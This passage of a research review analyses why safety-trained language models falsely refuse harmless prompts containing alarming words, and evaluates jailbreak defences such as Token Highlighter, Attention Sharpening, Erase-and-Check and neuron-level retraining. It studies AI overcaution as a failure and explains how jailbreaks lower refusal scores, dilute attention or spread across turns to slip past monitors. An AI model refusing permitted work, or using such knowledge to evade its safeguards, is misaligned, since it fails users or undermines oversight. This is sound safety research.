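Kim and Kim also looked for a change in how the models used the words of a prompt. For each prompt, they calculated the entropy of the first response token,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

which is low when the model is confident about the token and high when it is unsure. They then replaced the embedding of one prompt token with the average embedding of whitespace tokens and measured the change in $H$. This is a form of leave-one-out ablation with uncertainty as the score.

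The refusal-trained Llama was far more certain of its first token, with an average entropy on AdvBench of 0.04, compared with 1.11 for the model trained on reasons alone. Kim and Kim also inspected the attributions for 79 safe XSTest questions by hand. They judged the influential parts of the prompt meaningful in 78 cases (98.7%) for the reason-trained model but only 7 (about 9%) for the refusal-trained one. In the other 72 cases, the refusal-trained model's uncertainty depended on an isolated risky word (48 cases) or something meaningless (24).

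The contrast is large, but entropy is a strange score to use here because it doesn't distinguish a confident refusal from a confident answer. Suppose a model chooses between two openings, "I" for refusals and "Here" for answers. If replacing "kill" lowers the probability of "I" from 0.99 to 0.01, the decision reverses but the entropy stays at 0.056, so the word's measured influence is zero.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of uncertainty. The refusal-trained model's uncertainty is mostly between a stock opening and an answer, while the reason-trained model's may be spread across many ways to begin. Kim and Kim don't report how they selected the 79 questions or whether the people labelling them knew which model they were looking at. Repeating the analysis with the log-odds of refusal and blind labels would be fairly easy.

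### Attaching the refusal to one word

A better test of word dependence used five keywords: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Kim and Kim made five versions of a training set of 256 harmful requests, one for each keyword. In each version, they added the stock refusal only to responses to the roughly 51 requests that contained the keyword. The other responses gave only reasons. They tested each model on 50 harmless questions per keyword.

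The table shows Llama's compliance rate on these harmless questions. The last column averages the four versions that paired the refusal with a different keyword.

| Keyword in the question | No stock refusals | Refusals added for this word | Refusals added for another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
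| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

For four of the words, compliance fell only when the refusals were paired with that word. But compliance on "money" questions fell to 42% no matter which other word the refusals were paired with. Only 6 points of the apparent 24-point effect are therefore specific to "money", or three answers out of 50. Gemma and Qwen showed a similar general drop on "money", while Mistral showed it in only some versions.

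Llama already refused "money" questions most often, so a small general increase in caution could have affected them more. But "steal" questions, which it refused nearly as often, didn't show the same fall. A sixth version, with the refusal added to 51 randomly chosen responses, would have measured the general effect of stock refusals in the data.

The overall pattern is stronger than the "money" result suggests. In 18 of the 20 comparisons (four models and five keywords), compliance was lowest in the version that targeted the keyword, and in the other two that version tied for lowest. Every version used the same requests, so the differences must come from which responses had the refusal attached, or from chance in training. This is good evidence that a model can learn to associate a repeated refusal with a word, though some of the differences amount to only a few questions.

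### What happens during training

Liu and colleagues tried to observe the shortcuts forming during reinforcement learning. They trained reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response $i$, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

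with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the prompt teaches the model nothing about which response is better. Liu and colleagues used groups of four. If a model refuses half the time and the reward is all or nothing, its four responses get the same reward 12.5% of the time. At a refusal rate of 99%, this rises to 96%. So the training signal can disappear once a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, even if it does so for a bad reason.

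They tracked false refusals and a *template gap*, which is how much more often the model resists harmful prompts with the chat template than without it. They divide training into three phases. Up to about step 40, the reward, false refusals and template gap all rose, which they interpret as reliance on the template. From step 40 to about step 100, the gap narrowed while false refusals kept rising, which they interpret as a shift to sensitive words. After that, the reward levelled off near its maximum and the policy-gradient loss, the part of the loss that comes from the rewards, fell sharply.

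These curves are compatible with the shortcut argument, but they don't show what the model relied on. If training simply made a model refuse more of everything, the model might at one point refuse 90% of harmful prompts with the template and 40% without it, a gap of 50 points. Later the rates might be 99% and 90%, a gap of 9 points. The gap would narrow because the first rate can't go above 100%, even if the model never switched from relying on the template to relying on words.

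Rising false refusals don't show that the model depends on particular words either, because it could be reacting to whole topics or to the form of the questions. The loss curve is also hard to interpret, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. In the simplest form of GRPO, this makes the loss zero at the start of an update, however large its gradient is. Measuring the influence of particular words at several points in training would have been more informative than any of the curves.

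Liu and colleagues' theory explains reliance on the template better than reliance on particular words. They analyse a simple linear model with two inputs, a shortcut that is almost the same for every prompt and an intent that varies. If the target is always the same refusal, the model can produce it from the shortcut alone, so the error disappears before the model learns to use the intent. This problem is called *gradient starvation*. But a feature that is the same for every prompt acts like a constant, so it describes a template or a general tendency to refuse better than a word like "kill", which appears in only some prompts. Liu and colleagues call their analysis heuristic, and it would need harmless examples, like those in the toy model above, to explain reliance on a word.

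### Changing the data

Liu and colleagues' results with their remedy, DeShortcut-Align, are more informative than the curves because the remedy intervenes on the supposed causes. To weaken the influence of words, they had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing the words that the Token Sensitivity Score ranked highest in harmful requests, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer the harmless requests. To weaken the template's influence, they blocked the model's attention to it and trained the model to give the same safe response anyway.

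The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. "Withstood" is the share of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, for which another model judged the response safe. The false refusal rate is the average across XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject, with 100 questions from each.

| Training | Withstood | Template gap | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 1.2 | 1.7% |
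| GRPO | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| GRPO with matched harmless requests | 98.4% | 12.9 | 28.7% |
| GRPO with template training | 99.3% | 2.6 | 70.0% |
| GRPO with both | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% |

The two changes had mostly separate effects. Matched harmless requests cut false refusals by more than 45 points but roughly doubled the template gap. Template training reduced the gap but had little effect on false refusals. The full method also kept more of the model's general ability than plain GRPO did. The average score on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge was 67.7% before safety training, 65.8% after the full method and 63.9% after plain GRPO. With supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO, false refusals fell from 48.7% to 33.7%, but the share of harmful prompts the model withstood also fell, from 90.2% to 86.1%.

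All the harmless requests in the reinforcement learning data came from this method, so the plain GRPO model apparently trained only on harmful requests. Training on those alone doesn't reward answering. The model still solved 91.8% of a set of difficult maths problems, compared with 92.8% before training, so it didn't learn to refuse everything. But a fairer comparison would have included ordinary harmless requests in its training as well.

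Another of their controls measured how much the choice of words mattered. In supervised fine-tuning without the template part, harmless requests built around the most sensitive words reduced false refusals from 48.7% to 28.0%. Using randomly chosen words from the same harmful prompts instead reduced them to 35.3%, about two thirds of the improvement.

This suggests that much of the benefit comes from showing the model harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, whether or not attribution has found the right words. The words may still matter, because the method keeps up to 15 tokens, or half the tokens in a short prompt, and a random selection of that size will often include some sensitive ones.

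### Refusals that spread to similar prompts

There is a simpler account that doesn't need the model to learn words first and then run out of training signal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes false refusals to the way training on one prompt changes a model's response to another. When a model takes a small training step on prompt $x$ with response $y$, the change in the log-probability of $y$ for another prompt $x'$ is approximately

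$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output on $x$, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The important term, $K$, is the product of the gradients of the model's outputs for the two prompts, and it measures whether the same weight changes affect both. If $K$ is large, teaching the model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

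The paper fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that looked harmful, at a rate that rose above 20%. The paper also estimated $K$ for the first response token, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless ones that looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the ones that only looked harmful was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training, so fine-tuning did little to separate them.

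In the shortcut argument's toy model, the harmless question becomes a problem because the word's weight grows while the intent's weight stops growing. By contrast, if the model already represents the two kinds of prompt similarly, refusals spread from the first training step. The paper's solution is to push these representations apart before safety training. The method uses XSTest's 250 safe questions, so XSTest can't be an independent test of it.

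The analysis doesn't show that the words cause the similarity, because XSTest's harmful and harmless questions share much of their structure as well as their alarming words, while the ordinary prompts came from a different dataset. Adding questions such as "How do I stop a Python process?" would help separate the effect of "kill" from the effect of asking how to do something.

Early in training, a model may also become more likely to refuse in general, before it learns which prompts to answer. In one run, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% before falling again. The rise doesn't look like a reaction to a sensitive word, but this was a single prompt, and the probability was calculated from a fixed list of refusals.

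### Would a perfect judge look the same?

Some concentration is unavoidable, because even a perfect judge of intent would give most of the weight to the few words that separate a harmful request from a harmless one, such as "house" and "balloon". So neither a high Gini coefficient for refusals of such requests nor a large drop in the refusal score from deleting "bomb" shows that safety training went wrong. The sensitive words that Liu and colleagues found in harmful requests could also be the words that made those requests harmful.

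The two explanations predict different responses to a harmless request that contains an alarming word. A perfect judge would answer it, while a model using the word as a shortcut would refuse. Liu and colleagues tested this with 150 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones built from the same sensitive words. After plain GRPO, the model withstood 98.67% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.67% of the harmless ones. This rules out a perfect judge, but it doesn't show that the words themselves caused the refusals, because the matched prompts also share topics.

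DeShortcut-Align lowered the second figure to 32.67%, but the same method generated both the test questions and the training data, so the model could have learned to recognise the style of GPT-4o's harmless requests. False refusals also fell on XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject, which is better evidence that the improvement carries over to other questions.

Kim and Kim changed only the training responses, so their results distinguish between the explanations more clearly. The real differences between harmful and harmless requests were the same for every model, yet compliance on safe XSTest questions ranged from 39% to 74% in the table above. The keyword experiment provides even more specific evidence, since moving the refusal from one group of responses to another changed which harmless questions the model refused.

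A more modest version of the rival explanation is that the model judges danger imperfectly. An alarming word is real evidence of danger, and a small model that can't understand the rest of the question might reasonably give it a lot of weight. If so, larger models should make fewer false refusals after the same training. Kim and Kim found little sign of this. Trained on refusals with reasons, Qwen2.5 answered 47% of XSTest's safe questions at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion and 42% at 72 billion. Trained on reasons alone, the largest model answered 79%, so it could recognize many of the safe questions it refused after the other training.

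That is a strong argument that training makes false refusals worse, but it doesn't show how much of the *concentration* comes from training. Researchers could test this by using the same score to measure the contributions for the same harmful requests in a refusal-trained model and a reason-trained one. If the reason-trained model had fewer false refusals but its contributions were just as concentrated, the concentration would mostly reflect the requests. If its contributions were more spread out, training would be responsible for more of the concentration. Kim and Kim's entropy attributions come closest to this comparison, but they don't measure refusal or report a concentration figure.

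### Reasoning and safe completions

If stock refusals encourage shortcuts, training a model to reason about each request might help, because the reasoning differs from one request to the next, but the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested three other safety-trained reasoning models of the same size. RealSafe-R1, which learned from safety examples with written reasoning, refused 69% of harmless test questions, and STAR-1, trained in a similar way, refused 35%. TARS, trained with reinforcement learning, refused 12.3%, but it withstood 79% of harmful prompts, compared with 97.1% for DeShortcut-Align with GRPO. These models used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

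A model's reasoning can also follow a shortcut instead of correcting it. STAR-1 refused the request for fake phone-shop reviews when the prompt included the chat template. Without the template, it reasoned about how to make the reviews convincing and wrote an answer. On average, removing the template lowered the share of harmful prompts STAR-1 withstood by 15.4 percentage points.

Prompting a model to reason has even less effect. Kim and Kim put "Let's think step by step" before each question, and XSTest compliance rose from 39% to 41% for the refusal-trained Llama and from 71% to 72% for the reason-trained one. Neither model had learned to reason before refusing, so the result is better evidence about the prompt than about training on explicit reasoning.

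Another option is to train models on *safe completions*, responses that give as much help as is safe instead of simply accepting or refusing a request. Asked about a dangerous chemical, a model might explain its hazards and safe storage but not how to produce it. The right response then depends on the details of the request, so one stock sentence can't be the training target for every sensitive prompt. If the shortcut argument is right, this should make single words less influential.

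It might also make the influence harder to see. A model that overreacts to "kill" could give a vague, cautious answer instead of refusing, much as the "Thank you for asking!" model recommended a plumber. A score based on refusal openings would miss this. Reinforcement learning could also bring the problem back. If the reward function gives higher scores to cautious phrases whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, varied training examples won't be enough to stop the model from using those phrases in response to such words.

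Kim and Kim's reason-only responses partly test the idea, although they still withhold help. Llama answered 80% of XSTest's safe questions when the reasons named the requested action, compared with 66% when they used phrases such as "this kind of behavior". Compliance on MaliciousInstruct was also higher, at 5% instead of 2%, so the more specific reasons may have made the model slightly less safe.

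## What concentration implies for attacks and defences

The toy model of safety training that refuses a question about killing a Python process also almost always complies with harmful requests that contain no alarming word. Its refusal score is $u = 4.8w + 0.96c$, where $w$ records whether the prompt contains an alarming word and $c$ whether the intent is harmful. For these harmful requests, $w = -1$ and $c = 0.2$, so the score is −4.6 and the chance of refusal is 1%.

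If refusal depends on a few surface cues, and a harmful request can keep its meaning without them, then a model can understand the request and still fail to refuse it. Models learn to interpret language from much of the web but learn to refuse from far fewer examples, so they can probably understand more ways of wording a request than they have learned to refuse.

### Where the argument can fail

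False refusals alone don't establish this vulnerability. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the word "kill" may be sufficient for refusal, but the argument depends on the cues being necessary. A model could refuse harmless prompts because they contain "kill" and still refuse every harmful request that doesn't contain it. This may be why Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful answers.

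Newer models may also detect harm from context. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on 100 jailbreaks written in fluent, ordinary language. Versions of Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. Most of the prompts came from public sources, so some may have been in the models' training data. When harmful requests were spread over several turns, the four models that had refused everything gave harmful answers in 5.0% to 75.7% of conversations.

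Missing cues don't explain all of these failures, since a prompt that the paper presents as representative names its forbidden subjects openly. In the threshold model of refusal, extra text can lower the score even when the alarming words remain. If the threshold is 3 and an alarming word contributes 4, surrounding text that contributes −2 brings the total down to 2, and the model answers. A successful jailbreak is therefore evidence that refusal depends on a few words only if someone has checked which words changed the score.

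Zhao and colleagues found that a model may also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. A defence could read that signal directly and block the reply, but in Llama 3 and Qwen2 the signal missed many of the harmful requests that the models answered.

Finally, a separate classifier can check the output. The output may contain evidence that the prompt lacks, because a useful answer to a harmful request has to contain the harmful information in some form. But the classifier leaves the model itself unchanged, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) point out in *Addition by Subtraction*. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier, so the vulnerability argument matters most for open models.

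### Weakening the tokens that promote compliance

Defenders can use attribution too. In *Token Highlighter*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) observe that successful jailbreaks often make a model begin with an affirmative phrase. Their method looks for the prompt tokens that most influence such an opening and weakens them before the model replies. Unlike refusal triggers, these tokens make compliance more likely.

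The method scores a prompt $x$ by how readily the model would produce a fixed reply $y$, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The *affirmation loss* is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

and the influence of token $i$, with embedding $e_i$, is the gradient norm

$$g_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \log p(y \mid x) \big\rVert_2$$

The defence then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt followed by the affirmative reply, and compute the loss.
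2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient for every prompt token.
3. Select the fraction $\alpha$ of tokens with the largest norms.
4. Multiply the embeddings of those tokens by $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1.
5. Generate the real reply from the altered embeddings.

Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25, so the method weakens five tokens of a 20-token prompt. They set $\beta$ to 0.3 for Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, and to 0.5 for Llama 2's own chat version. They call weakening the tokens *soft removal*, and prefer it to deleting them because earlier studies had found that deletion makes answers to ordinary requests considerably worse.

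The gradient norm doesn't show which tokens promote compliance, however, because it has no sign. Suppose a model has only two possible replies, the affirmative one with probability $p$ and a refusal with probability $1-p$. The refusal log-odds are $s = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$, and differentiating gives

$$\big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \log p \big\rVert = (1-p)\,\big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} s \big\rVert$$

The factor $1-p$ is the same for every token, so the method would rank the tokens in the same order if it were designed to find refusal triggers. "Bomb" could come first because it makes the affirmative reply *less* likely, and shrinking its embedding would then weaken the refusal. Real models have many possible replies, so the two rankings can differ, but the norm still doesn't distinguish tokens that make the affirmative reply more likely from tokens that make it less likely. The signed product $e_i \cdot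 \nabla_{e_i} \log p$ would help to separate them with almost no extra computation, and the defence could then shrink only the embeddings of tokens with positive values.

Even so, the method seems to work fairly well on the attacks its developers tried. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) compared seven defences on Vicuna-7B against six kinds of jailbreak. It measured answer quality by *win rate*, the share of general instructions for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. Token Highlighter and another detector, Gradient Cuff, greatly reduced successful attacks while keeping the win rate close to that of the undefended model. A defence that rewrites the prompt in several ways blocked more attacks but cut the win rate by more than half. Chen helped develop both Token Highlighter and Gradient Cuff, so an independent comparison would be useful.

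The defence needs only one extra forward pass and one backward pass per prompt, whereas several other defences process many altered copies. Its strength is adjustable, but Hu and colleagues report that, with $\beta$ fixed, weakening a larger share of the tokens lowers the win rate as well as the attack success rate.

### Attention to the harmful part of a request

Token Highlighter weakens influential tokens without explaining how a jailbreak changes the model's decision. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for an explanation in the attention weights. In the jailbreaks they studied, the harmful request stays in the prompt, and the attacker changes the text around it. They added up the attention that the last prompt token pays to the request's tokens, $U$, and compared the total with its value when the request appears alone:

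$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\sum_{i \in U} a_i^{\text{with added text}}}{\sum_{i \in U} a_i^{\text{request alone}}}$$

In Gemma-2-9B, the median rate over all layers and heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of one kind of attack to about 0.3 at the end. Any added text takes some attention away from the request, because a head's weights add up to 1. If the request makes up half of a 40-token prompt and attention is uniform, adding any 40 tokens halves the rate. But the added text stayed the same length throughout the attack, so its length can't explain the fall.

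In four models and three kinds of jailbreak, the researchers found that replacing more of the added text with a meaningless placeholder raised the attention rate and made the attacks less successful. Token Highlighter also raised the rate as its strength increased. These results don't prove that lost attention causes the jailbreak, because attention weights leave out what each token passes on. The added text could change the decision in some other way and reduce attention to the request as a side effect.

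Their proposed defence, *Attention Sharpening*, changes the weights directly. If $z_i$ is the raw attention score of prompt token $i$ and $A$ is the total attention that the head pays to the prompt, the new weight is

$$a_i' = A\,\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ below 1 shifts weight toward the tokens that already have the most. At $T = 0.5$, the ratio between any two tokens' weights is squared.

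Sharpening can restore attention to the harmful request or reduce it. If two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, sharpening at $T = 0.5$ changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31, so a harmful word that started at 0.4 would lose influence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the attack may still fail, because a model that overlooks the harmful request can't answer it properly. The defence is therefore a weak test of their explanation, since it could block attacks without reversing the loss of attention. Sharpening also makes each head depend on fewer tokens, which might increase concentration.

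The table compares the two defences on jailbreaks that had all succeeded against the undefended models. The first two columns of figures give the percentage that still succeeded, and the last three give win rates.

| Model | Attacks, Token Highlighter | Attacks, Attention Sharpening | Win rate, no defence | Win rate, Token Highlighter | Win rate, Attention Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 75 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |
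| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 53 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 47 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 28 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 84.4 |

About half of the attacks still succeeded on average with either defence. Attention Sharpening did slightly worse than Token Highlighter on both measures, but it adds no computing time or memory. *Attention Slipping* estimates that Token Highlighter doubles the memory needed. That estimate is probably too high, because the method needs gradients only for the embeddings, not for the model's weights.

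The paper also compares them with SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in many copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. SmoothLLM let only 29% of the attacks through but lowered the average win rate from 83.2% to 66.1%. The researchers say they tuned the rival defences to match their own method's attack success rate, but SmoothLLM blocked far more attacks than their method did. A milder setting might have preserved more of the win rate.

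### Prompts without a compact part to remove

Token Highlighter can help only if weakening a limited group of tokens stops the model from complying. Pratap and colleagues tested six other defences on "semantic jailbreaks", which they define as fluent prompts that cannot be neutralised by removing any compact group of tokens, because the attack depends on the meaning of the whole prompt.

Their clearest test of this idea uses *Erase-and-Check*, which deletes increasing amounts of text from the end of a prompt and passes each shortened version to a safety filter. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request $P$, and the defence tries every deletion up to that length, one of the deletions leaves $P$ alone. For any such added text $a$, this guarantees on average that

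$$\Pr(\text{block } P + a) \geq \Pr(\text{filter flags } P)$$

The guarantee doesn't apply when the harmful meaning is spread across the whole prompt. In the audit, attacks succeeded 13.2% of the time whether the defence could erase up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the text, compared with 13.3% with no defence. For any given prompt, the filter classified every shortened version the same way.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that no contiguous part of these prompts makes the attack work, but they deleted text only from the end. An opening paragraph that makes a harmful request look like fiction would remain after even their longest deletion. Deleting each part of the prompt in turn could show whether such a paragraph is necessary. The average attack success rate also had little room to fall, since four of the six models refused every prompt without any defence.

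Other defences failed for related reasons. A filter that looks for improbable text flagged nothing in 3,000 checks, as expected, because the prompts were fluent. Phi-4's rate of harmful answers rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, an increase the paper calls statistically significant ($p \approx 0.03$). But the audit made 30 comparisons between defended and undefended models, so chance alone would produce about one result that extreme.

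A program that monitored whole conversations caught only 12.1% of the successful multi-turn jailbreaks. It also flagged 15.1% of the conversations without a successful jailbreak, which the paper counts as false alarms. But these conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so the figure doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users.

The audit didn't include Token Highlighter, which can weaken tokens anywhere in a prompt and so doesn't depend on harmful text being at the end. But if the request's meaning is spread across many tokens, the model may still understand and answer it after the method weakens a quarter of the tokens.

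### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Another approach is to make refusal less concentrated. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's ABS-Align spreads refusal over more of a model's neurons, but it doesn't directly change how many words of the prompt a refusal depends on.

The method first identifies neurons that respond differently to matched harmful and harmless prompts. It then switches off the most important ones and trains the rest of the network with DPO to prefer safe responses. As training continues, it switches off more of these neurons until all are off, so other parts of the network have to learn to produce refusals. At the end, it switches them back on. Switching them all off at the start worked less well, perhaps because it damages the model too much for a short training run to repair.

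The table shows results before and after this training. The harm score, from 0 to 1, measures how useful the model's responses to harmful requests are with its refusal direction removed. The next column gives the share of harmful requests the models answered under ten kinds of rewording.

| Model | Harm score | Reworded harmful requests answered | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
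| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

The choice of which neurons to switch off during training mattered for defending against attacks that silence neurons. On Gemma, such an attack scored 0.71 before training and 0.23 after ABS-Align. The same DPO training with no neurons switched off lowered the score only to 0.52, and with random neurons switched off, to 0.50. The paper doesn't report these controls for the reworded requests, so ordinary extra safety training may account for much of the improvement on them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also didn't measure how the words of a prompt contribute to refusal, so the results on reworded requests are at best indirect evidence that the models depend less on particular words.

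The low false-refusal rates come from an easy test. The training data included 150 of XSTest's 250 safe questions, and the test used the other 100, which are very similar. Each test question changes the rate by one percentage point, and the team counted refusals by keyword.

Similar training data doesn't guarantee a low rate, however. Deep Refusal, a rival method, also trained on examples from XSTest, yet its version of Llama-3-8B refused 48% of the test questions. On Gemma, the two control versions refused 7% and 6%, compared with 4% for ABS-Align. According to the paper's text, the controls refused slightly less, but its table shows they refused slightly more. The difference is only two or three questions, so it is little evidence that spreading refusal over more neurons causes or prevents false refusals.

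### Less sensitivity to a word

Making a model less sensitive to a word affects every prompt that contains the word. If training lowers only the word's contribution to the refusal score, the model stops refusing any of these prompts whose score was above the threshold by no more than the reduction.

Suppose the refusal threshold is 3 and "strangle" contributes 4. A question about strangling Christmas lights scores 4, so the model wrongly refuses it. Lowering the word's contribution to 2 fixes this. But if "person" contributes only 0.5, the score for a question about strangling a person falls from 4.5 to 2.5, and the model answers that too. If "person" contributes 3, the score falls from 7 to 5 and the model still refuses. The number of correct refusals lost therefore depends on how many harmful requests contain little besides the flagged word to identify them as harmful. In Yuan and colleagues'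 experiments on XSB, suppressing flagged words made every model answer more of both the safe and the unsafe prompts.

Token Highlighter carries the opposite risk, because it is designed to weaken words that support an answer. In the question about killing a Python process, the word "Python" makes the request safe, so shrinking its embedding could produce a false refusal. Chen describes the choice as a trade-off between safety and capability, and measures capability by the win rate. A set of general instructions contains few questions like this one, so a defence could refuse many such questions and still keep a high win rate.

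Training can improve the trade-off by reducing the weight of an alarming word and giving more weight to other evidence. Training on the matched harmless requests in DeShortcut-Align may work this way, since it cut false refusals much more than it reduced resistance to harmful prompts. In the example, if the weight of "strangle" falls from 4 to 2 and the weight of "person" rises from 0.5 to 2, the question about a person scores 4 and the one about Christmas lights scores 2, so the model refuses only the dangerous question.
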